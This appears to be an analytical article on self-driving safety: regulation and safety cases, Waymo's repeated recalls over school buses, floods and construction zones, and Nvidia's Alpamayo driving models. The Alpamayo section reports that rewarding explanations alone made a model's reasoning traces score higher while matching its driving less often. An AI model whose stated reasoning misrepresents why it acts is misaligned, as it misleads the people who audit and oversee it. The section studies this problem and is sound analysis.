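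The drafters chose to base the rules more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods with pass marks. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-rule tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, attributes this explanation to the drafting group's Japanese co-chair. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

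A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, from first design to the last car's retirement, and auditors must examine it. According to the summary of the requirements in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the maker must then test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and use the results in a safety case for the whole driving task. Once the vehicle is on sale, the maker must monitor its performance, report on it and store safety-related data.

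Simulated tests count only if the maker can show that the simulator is credible, according to UN News (2026). Waabi's Raquel Urtasun has called for something similar.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the car must meet the standard of a "competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable safety risk. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves the maker to explain how it determines and applies the human-driver standard. A company might compare its car with a model of an attentive driver, define the behaviour expected in each situation, or combine such methods, and the guidance does not presume that any method is better than another. This suits cars that work in different ways, but two companies could meet the same standard with quite different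 levels of safety.

Makers will probably have to start without final guidance. The UN's vehicle-rules forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 is due to take effect about two months before that.

Reporting only crashes would reveal some problems too late, so regulators are also interested in warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a European Commission presentation that tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded human driving. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means that, given one crash and one ordinary moment, the crash would score as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Even good measures like these can produce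 many false alarms because ordinary moments vastly outnumber crashes. Neither measure would reliably flag a car passing a school bus on a clear road.

The rules also leave some questions about learned systems unresolved. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end models need their own requirements. It was concerned that people can't see how such a model reaches a decision, may struggle to reproduce a failure and may never find its cause after a crash. These are serious problems for a safety case, because an investigator who can't find the cause can't tell which of its claims was false.

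The Netherlands has suggested regulating how companies manage their AI, including its data, testing and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), this would avoid the need for special tests for AI products and new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that retrain often, but Waymo's school bus fault appeared with a routine release. The UK has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

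### What governments require now

The United States voted for the global regulation, but its federal rules don't require a safety case before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, and states decide who may operate on their roads (*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, 2026). On 31 July 2026, NHTSA invited comments on new guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until at least July 2027.

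California goes further by requiring a safety case for its permits, in addition to test miles. These rules apply only to companies that want to operate there.

The European Union already requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before sale, under the binding *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. According to its opening provisions, these systems are too complex to assess through performance tests alone, so the manufacturer must also supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risk.

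In Britain, the Scottish Law Commission weighed several safety standards in a report on automated vehicles, including "safer than the average human driver". Some of the people it consulted considered all the options too low. Parliament chose a different comparison in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

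China is preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). By late June 2026 the draft was complete and going through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The standard adds standardised test scenarios, which let outsiders compare cars, though developers may tune their cars to the scenarios, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned.

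### Waymo's version

Waymo had a safety case framework before any of these governments voted in Geneva. Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company described it in the 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The framework's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the supporting argument divides hazards by source. Architectural hazards, such as a failed sensor, come from the vehicle's hardware and software. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives when everything works. Operational hazards, such as a stranded car blocking a street, come from running the service.

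Waymo sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and compares each proposed software release with them. Reviewers also assess whether the evidence and reasoning are credible, since passing many tests is weak evidence if the tests are poor. In another 2023 paper, Waymo researchers argued that judgements about individual events need to supplement fleet-wide statistics. This is sensible because averages can hide rare failures.

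The framework is close to what Koopman wants and much more than most developers have published. But Waymo has published only its method for constructing the argument, not the full case with the thresholds and results that would let others judge it. The framework was also already in place when Waymo released the software that made its cars leave school buses too early, so a good structure didn't ensure that the company had included the right test.

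### Paperwork, self-assessment and delay

Safety cases can fail badly. A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had treated it as a box-ticking exercise, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. A company with 200 million driverless miles could easily make the same assumption about its vehicles.

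Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, with those responsible for the aircraft doing most of the writing. Defeaters and performance indicators also help because engineers must state what would prove them wrong. They work only if someone has the authority to stop a release when the engineers are proved wrong.

A related worry is that the maker writes its own safety case and has an incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. Boeing, for example, had analysed the flight-control feature involved in the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, but assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation. The US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

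No outsider knows a driving system well enough to write the whole safety case, so the realistic remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge it. European approval authorities can refuse to approve a vehicle, which gives them a reason to examine the case closely and some power if they find a problem. They still need staff who understand neural networks. They also need access to the evidence, which could be difficult to get when one company supplies the driving system and another builds the car. A British paper on approving driving systems separately from the car warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

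The objection that delay leads to more deaths is harder to answer. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths over several decades than releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers. Waymo makes a similar argument about its own delays.

In the short term, delaying release would lead to fewer deaths than this suggests. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 400 million miles. At the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about five deaths over that distance. Even if robotaxis prevented all of them, keeping the whole fleet off the road for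 a year would lead to about five more deaths. But the agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035, and the same calculation gives between 420 and 1,800 deaths a year. The main danger is therefore that delays now will hold back the much larger fleet later.

Koopman's side has two good replies. First, Kalra and Groves compared outcomes for cars whose safety was known, and a safety case is one way to find out whether a particular car is safer than a human driver. Second, releasing a car too early can also cause delay. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise lost its driverless permit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following year. These replies justify requiring a safety case, but they don't justify every delay in reviewing one. A slow review would do real harm if the car were already much safer than human drivers.

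Koopman agrees that nobody can list every hazard. He thinks there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. A safety case must therefore also include an argument that the car will recognise situations it can't handle, although learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly those situations. When a hazard has been missed, he wants companies to act the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story, and he warns that retraining might not fix the problem.

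## Whether fixing failures on the road makes the system safe

Waymo has had to correct several failures in public, so its record is a good test of Koopman's warning that retraining might not fix a problem. Correcting mistakes can make a fleet safe only if the corrections work and new kinds of mistake become rarer. A company might fix every fault permanently but keep encountering new ones, or it might encounter the same few faults repeatedly because its corrections fail.

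### The school bus failures by date

Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). But Waymo told NHTSA in its recall filing that the behaviour appeared only with the software it released on 20 August. If the district's dates are right, either some of the Atlanta cases had another cause or the fault was older than Waymo thought.

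On 22 September, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that was letting students off. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done similar things before.

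Waymo's engineers identified a cause in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed extended stop arms. They wrote a correction, which the company installed on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo also wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. Later that month, the district replied with a list of 19 times Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo wrote, including one while a student was still in the road. Some of these may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the updates.

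The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept operating during those hours.

The staged installation can't explain why a car passed a stopped bus on 1 December, because every car had the update by then. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official cited in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

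Waymo's Safety Board decided the next day to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo named as the remedy the software it had already finished installing on 17 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district complained in January that violations had continued after both an update and a recall, but these were the same correction.

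The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. A March 2026 Wired article reported that this didn't work, and Koopman cites it as a sign that retraining can fail.

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that there was no school bus with active signals, and the car drove past the bus. Another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route two days later. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month, as School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reported.

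On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to check whether an earlier recall had worked. According to the agency's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, it opened the query because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the remedy.

The published counts come from different organisations and measure different things:

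| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's school district | Passes of stopped buses, May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin's school district | Illegal passes since the start of the 2025–26 school year | 19 by late November, 20 by early December, 24 by mid-January |
| Waymo, in its recall filing | Police citations for the recalled behaviour, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
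| NHTSA | Incidents identified in its investigation | Total withheld, most after 17 November 2025 |
| NTSB | Incidents given a date in its preliminary account | 2, on 12 and 14 January 2026 |

Adding these counts together could count the same event more than once, because it can appear in several rows. The counts are also hard to reconcile. The two districts had reported about 25 passes by late November, nearly all from before the update was complete, and Austin reported only about five more by mid-January. If most of NHTSA's incidents came after the update, the agency must either know of many that the districts had not announced or have left out many that they had. The website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin and marks both Waymo's own count and the total as confidential.

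The update may have helped in Austin. Illegal passes in the district fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.6 a week (five in roughly eight weeks). But those eight weeks included school holidays, and five is a very small number to judge from.

### The figures missing from both sides

Waymo points out that its cars hit nobody in these incidents. NHTSA is separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo has also said its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. In November 2026 it told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it had received no citations since March.

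Eight months without a citation is encouraging for a fleet that had received 12 in about seven weeks, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the early reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. Waymo's own monitoring found the earliest event that the company linked to the recalled fault, and that event did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of those eight months.

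The two sides disagree completely about how the cars compare with people. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the November update had made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman's rough calculation made them "perhaps 10x worse". Neither has published the working. To settle the matter, somebody would need to know:

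- how many stopped buses with active signals the cars met, for each city and software version;
- how many of those they passed illegally, including passes that no camera or police officer recorded;
- how often human drivers in the same position do so.

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as an encounter. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars encounter 5,000 school buses a week and pass two illegally, a failure rate of one in 2,500. If 4,500 of those buses were moving, the cars met only 500 stopped buses, and the failure rate is one in 250.

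The rate at which human drivers pass buses illegally is just as easy to get wrong. Education Week (2026) reports that some security videos show human drivers passing the buses alongside the automated cars. Counting illegal passes per bus would make human drivers look far worse than they are, since dozens of them may meet the same bus. The fair comparison is between one Waymo and one human-driven car, each approaching a stopped bus from the same direction on the same kind of road.

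Waymo could publish most of the figures about its own cars. Its Safety Board reviewed human drivers' violation rates before deciding on the recall, so it evidently had some basis for comparison. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company about similar incidents, but the resulting counts remain confidential.

### Why the cars kept passing

Only two of the proposed explanations have direct evidence behind them, and neither covers every incident.

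Waymo's engineers traced some of the passes to the conflict between staying stopped and keeping out of the bus's way. They had the cars' logs and could name the release that caused the problem, so their explanation is probably right for the incidents they examined. But it doesn't explain why Atlanta's district was reporting passes in May, or why cars kept passing buses after the company reversed the priority.

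The other documented cause is human error, but the NTSB has described only the one wrong answer on 12 January. Its preliminary account doesn't yet give a probable cause. Nobody has published how many of the other cars had sent requests for help.

Detection may also have failed. On 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, the car sent a prompt asking whether there was a school bus with active signals, which suggests that its software could not determine this. But the car may send that prompt as a precaution whenever it stops for a bus, and one prompt is not enough to show that poor detection caused the other passes.

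Koopman suggests that the cars may misunderstand context, as they might with a construction worker's stop sign. A car that treated a bus's stop arm like a sign on a post would stop briefly and drive on, as several Waymos did. Waymo's conflict of priorities fits that behaviour well too, and no published evidence distinguishes between the two explanations.

Others blame unrepresentative training data. Koopman says any mistake made without an equipment defect is, by definition, something the system was under-trained on. An explanation that broad can't be wrong, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to change. A narrower explanation is that the training data included too few buses like Austin's. The district's help should have reduced that problem, so the reported failure of that help is some evidence against this explanation. Alternatively, the recordings may have contained plenty of buses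 but too many human drivers going past them.

Koopman speculates that end-to-end training makes bad habits hard to remove, because engineers have to guess which examples will change the network's behaviour without damaging something else. The continued violations are consistent with this, but Waymo's engineers were able to find a particular feature and change its priority, which is easier in a system with identifiable parts.

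Most likely, several faults were producing the same illegal act, and the November update removed one of them. NHTSA allowed for this when it asked for the "cause(s)" of the later reports. If so, the engineers may have fixed that fault properly and still been wrong to tell Austin that the problem was solved.

Koopman sees two possible explanations, both troubling for validation. If the cars had been passing buses all along, Waymo either didn't know or didn't act until the public noticed. If the behaviour was new, Waymo's earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. There is some evidence for both. The Atlanta reports go back to May, and Waymo's filing refers to "increased rates" of passing, which suggests that some cars were already passing buses before the increase. The August release then seems to have made the problem worse.

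### Whether remote assistants can supply the common sense

If a car can't be taught every situation in advance, a company can have people handle the ones it doesn't understand. Koopman thinks this is what robotaxi companies already do, whatever they say about full autonomy. He regards their services as a hybrid in which a computer does most of the driving and people provide the common sense. He has no objection to that, but he says its safety depends on four conditions:

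- The car must know when to ask.
- The assistant must understand the situation.
- The assistant must have enough time and control to resolve it.
- Something must limit the harm when the assistant is wrong.

The 12 January incident is a useful test because the Waymo's software obeyed the law at first. The car was travelling towards the bus on an undivided five-lane road, and it was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers then broke the law, three by passing the bus from behind and one by driving past it in the lane beside the Waymo. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

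The car therefore met the condition that Koopman considers a huge technical challenge. It recognised its uncertainty, stopped and asked a sensible question.

The assistant clearly did not understand the situation, even though the bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The reason is unknown. The assistant may have had a poor image, seen only a moment of video, or made a careless mistake. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as a better camera view, a replay of the previous ten seconds, or more training.

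Time should not have been a problem, because the car was stopped and could have kept waiting. The NTSB has not published how long the assistant took to reply, or whether the company sets a target for quick replies. The assistant had enough control, because a one-word reply set the car moving.

The arrangement was weakest at guarding against wrong answers. Koopman thinks a car that asks about the colour of a traffic light can't be expected to catch the assistant's mistake before it drives into the junction. A car can be more cautious around a stopped school bus. Waiting does little harm, as the bus will usually fold its arm and leave within a minute or so, while a wrong decision to go could kill a child. The company could have the car wait until the bus moves, or require a second assistant to agree before it passes anything that might be a school bus. As with Mobileye's paired sensors, a second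 opinion would help much less if both assistants were looking at the same unclear picture.

This incident is good evidence against treating a remote person as a reliable source of common sense, but it is only one case. Remote assistants may have prevented hundreds of similar violations. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the assistants make the cars safer around school buses overall without knowing how many requests they receive and what share they answer wrongly.

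The problem will get harder as fleets grow. Koopman warns that an event such as a power cut can confuse many robotaxis at once, when the company has only enough staff for ordinary demand. Waymo's cars have already shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Flooded roads

In the spring of 2026, Waymo had to recall its cars for two kinds of failure that had nothing to do with school buses.

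On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The car detected the hazard and responded to it, but too weakly. A rule to stop for water of unknown depth would have prevented this failure. So might the common-sense inference that a driver who can't see the road surface doesn't know how deep the water is. Waymo's account does not mention any request for remote help, though a person might have helped in such an uncertain situation.

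Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when they were likely to flood. This restriction needed no retraining, because it narrowed the operational design domain instead of improving the driving, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. Later in May, about a week after announcing the recall, Waymo paused all service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026). When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy.

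### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

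In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Bay Area failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The Phoenix cars had not recognised the signs. Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police pursued it.

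Waymo stopped freeway service again the day after the Bay Area failures and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow down whenever the car might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

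On 5 November, a little over four months later, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars carrying out a traffic break, in which police slow or hold the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The company said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and its cars hit nothing.

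The June correction did not stop the failure it was meant to stop, even though Waymo had changed the software, the maps and the remote assistance together. It may still have reduced the number of incursions, but no published figure shows how many construction zones the cars handled properly between June and November.

The traffic break shows how narrow a correction can be. Waymo's recall software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but the company described this improvement only for cars that had detected a possible construction zone. A human driver would see police holding back traffic elsewhere on a freeway as much the same problem, but a system trained or programmed for roadworks may treat it as a new one.

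These failures also came in groups. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three near Burlingame. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will usually read it correctly, but cars that run the same software can all repeat the mistake until somebody intervenes. Because a fleet shares errors as widely as lessons, a fast way to close a road or an area to all its cars is very valuable. Waymo used one for floods and freeways, but not for Austin's buses, where the school district's request would have meant losing more than eight hours of service on each school day.

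### Whether new failures run out

Even if every correction worked perfectly, the long tail of rare failures might keep a fleet from becoming safe in any reasonable time. Koopman made this argument in his 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* and still stands by it.

How much fixing failures improves safety depends heavily on the number of hazards. One hypothetical fleet faces 1,000 different hazards, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles on average. Another faces 100,000 hazards, each of which turns up once in 10 billion miles on average. Both fleets meet a hazard about every 100,000 miles, so they start out equally dangerous if all the hazards are equally harmful.

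Now suppose that engineers remove each hazard completely the first time a car meets it. If a hazard turns up p times per mile on average, the chance that it is still waiting after m miles is

e^(−pm).

After 100 million miles, pm is 1 for the first fleet and 0.01 for the second. The first therefore still has 37% of its original risk, while the second has 99%.

| Miles driven | Risk remaining with 1,000 hazards | Risk remaining with 100,000 rarer hazards |
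|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 37% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 90% |
| 10 billion | Practically none | 37% |

In the first 100 million miles, engineers at the second company would have removed about 995 hazards, compared with 632 at the first. They could truthfully have said that they had fixed every known problem, but their cars would be only 1% safer than at the start.

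The calculation assumes that the first correction always works. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, 61% of the first fleet's risk would remain after 100 million miles instead of 37%. The calculation also assumes that corrections cause no new problems and that driving conditions stay the same. But Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars worse around school buses, and a move onto freeways or into a rainier city exposes the fleet to new hazards.

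However, the assumption that every hazard is separate is too pessimistic. It implies that learning to handle a mattress in the road doesn't help with a ladder. Suppose instead that the second fleet's 100,000 hazards fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that a correction for any member removes the whole family. Each family then turns up once in 100 million miles, and the second fleet improves exactly as fast as the first. Whether fixing failures can make a fleet safe therefore depends less on the number of possible hazards than on how many of them each correction covers.

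A company could get some idea of which imaginary fleet its own resembles by counting how often the same kinds of failure repeat. If neither fleet corrected anything, each would have about 1,000 failures in 100 million miles. About 370 of these would be repeats in the first fleet, compared with only about five in the second. A high share of repeats is therefore encouraging, because engineers can prevent them by correcting failures they have already seen, as long as the corrections last.

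Waymo hasn't published such a count, and its recalls are a crude substitute. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted the school bus recall as the company's fourth in two years, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the construction-zone recall as its sixth. The first three, in 2024 and 2025, followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a telephone pole, and gates and chains. Three of the six recalls came before Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and three came after. New failures don't seem to be running out, but six recalls are too few to show a trend, and the fleet was growing and entering new places throughout.

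A wider search found much more variety. In June 2026, CNN identified hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly run red lights, driven into oncoming traffic, entered crime scenes or come within inches of pedestrians, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of its rides were uneventful. Waymo may be right, but that doesn't answer Koopman's argument, because a long tail consists of isolated incidents.

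Koopman wants companies to catch enough rare cases that people would accept the risk from the rest. He thinks companies are easily a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured how many hazards remain or how harmful they are. A fleet that fails in many different unfamiliar situations could still be safer than human drivers if most of those failures were minor.

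The failures behind the three recent recalls may be related. At the school buses, on the flooded road and in at least some of the Bay Area roadworks, the software may have had enough information to stop but gave something else more weight. Waymo corrected or restricted each situation separately. A driver who learned from the school bus to put a signal to stop ahead of the wish to keep moving might have done the same at the roadwork cones.

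## Whether a driving model's stated reasoning steers the car

Nvidia trains driving models on the reasons for a driver's actions as well as the actions themselves, so that lessons learned from a school bus might carry over to a row of cones. Its Alpamayo family of vision-language-action models is the leading attempt to put causal reasoning into a learned driving model. For each scene, an Alpamayo model writes a reasoning trace such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and plans a path for about the next six seconds. Nvidia claims in *LLM Info*, a product summary, that this makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation".

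People who praise such models often run three claims together:

- Training a model on written reasons makes it drive better.
- The trace that a model writes affects the path it then plans.
- The trace gives the true reason for that path.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a model's reasoning "functional" if it improves the driving and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Similarly, a student who practises writing out every step may get better at algebra, yet recognise the answer in the exam and fill in the steps afterwards. The practice would have helped, but the written steps wouldn't show how the student reached the answer.

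### Labelling causes before effects

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the first reasoning model in the family, criticizes many explanations in earlier driving datasets as useless. Some only advise caution or mention the sunny weather. Others cite events that happened after the driver acted, because the labeller had watched the whole video.

Nvidia's alternative is a dataset called Chain of Causation. Human labellers and their tools produce each trace in five steps:

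1. Choose a clip in which the driver makes a clear decision, such as stopping for a light or moving over for roadworks.
2. Mark the moment of decision, usually half a second before the driver reacts.
3. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list what could affect the decision.
4. Watch the next six seconds, discard the clip if the driving is unsafe or illegal, and otherwise pick the driver's decision from a fixed list. The list has seven choices for speed and eight for steering.
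5. Write a sentence that links the decision to the causes from step 3.

At a school bus, a labeller would note the extended stop arm, then watch the driver brake, and then choose "stop for static constraints", a category that includes school bus rules. Listing the possible causes before seeing the driver's reaction keeps hindsight from influencing the list, which guards against one form of causal confusion.

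The dataset contains 700,000 video segments, so people can't label most of it by hand. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 follow similar steps automatically, and Nvidia wants people to verify about a tenth of the data. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 traces and scored the structured ones more than twice as high for causal accuracy as free-form explanations. Its grades agreed with human graders' 92% of the time. Nvidia reports that automatic labels from its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, have a similarity score of 0.652 against experts' annotations on 8,000 clips, which makes them a usable but imperfect substitute for expert labels.

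The labels record what a person or an AI model believed had caused a human driver's action. Nobody tested those beliefs by removing the pedestrian to see whether the driver would still have braked, so calling this "causation" overstates what the process can establish. A model can also learn to write similar sentences without choosing its own actions for those reasons.

### From the sentence to the path

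Alpamayo-R1 has two connected networks. The larger one is a language model called Cosmos-Reason, which processes the images and the car's recent motion and then writes the trace. The smaller one, the "action expert", plans the path. It starts with random values for 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second, and improves them over five or ten rounds:

new plan = old plan + step size × v(old plan, images, motion, trace).

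Here v is the correction the network has learned to make. The method is related to the diffusion models that turn random noise into pictures.

As the formula shows, the trace can influence the car's path but doesn't have to, because the action expert also has access to what the language model extracted from the images and the motion history. If there is a red light ahead, the action expert can brake in response to the light itself, whatever the trace contains.

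Nvidia trains the model in three stages. It first teaches the language model to predict paths, written as strings of 128 special symbols, and trains the action expert to produce the same paths as smooth motion. The model then learns to imitate the Chain of Causation traces and the human driving paired with them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each scene and earns three rewards. For the first, another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. For the second, a simple program gives a point for consistency if the braking and steering in the path match the behaviour described in the trace. The third favours paths that are smooth, close to the human driver's and free of collisions.

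Nvidia added the rewards one at a time to a small version of the model:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Traces that match the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only good explanations (second row), the explanations improved a great deal but matched the driving less often. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have thought it was getting better at acting on its reasons, when it was getting worse. The consistency reward more than reversed the decline, although about one trace in six still didn't match the driving.

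### What reasoning adds to the driving

Most of the evidence uses average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between two paths at matching moments:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,

where d₁ is the distance between the two positions at the first moment, d₂ the distance at the second, and so on for n moments.

Suppose a human driver stays stopped behind a school bus for four seconds, while a model plans to pull away at 1 metre per second squared. After one, two, three and four seconds, the model's car would be 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 metres ahead of the human's. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these four distances, 3.75 metres. ADE doesn't account for direction or danger, so a metre of error towards a cyclist counts the same as a metre along an empty road.

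In its open-loop tests, Nvidia had each version of the model propose six paths and scored only the one closest to the human driver's. One version had learned only paths, one had also learned to name the manoeuvre without giving a reason, and one had learned full Chain of Causation traces. The table gives the average error in metres over about six seconds.

| Model and test | Path only | Manoeuvre named | Full reasoning |
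|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion, route given, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasoning reduced the error in every test, by between 2% and 7% in ordinary scenes and by nearly 13% in difficult ones. This fits Nvidia's argument that reasons help most where examples are scarce. But about half of the improvement in the difficult scenes came from naming the manoeuvre without giving a cause. Scoring only the best of six paths also understates the error of every version, since a car can drive only one. When Nvidia scored the small model's most likely path instead, the error was about 2 metres.

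These tests can't separate the benefit of learning from reasons from the benefit of writing them down while driving, because the reasoning model did both and the path-only model did neither. To separate them, Nvidia would have to train a model on reasons and then stop it from writing any.

The closed-loop evidence is weaker. An early version of the paper reports tests on 75 difficult 20-second scenes in Nvidia's AlpaSim simulator. The car left the road in 11% of scenes with reasoning and 17% without it, and had a close encounter with another road user in 3% with reasoning and 4% without it. Nvidia has since revised its closed-loop results, and the difference in close encounters in the early version was only about one scene. When Nvidia counted only the encounters the car was responsible for, the two models drove almost the same distance between events, 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. The other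 vehicles also repeated their recorded movements instead of reacting to the car, a limitation shared by Waymo's simulations.

Nvidia also put the model in a test car, which drove through city traffic without a human taking over. In the paper, Nvidia doesn't report how far the car drove or how a version without reasoning did on the same streets, so the road test shows only that the system can run in a real car.

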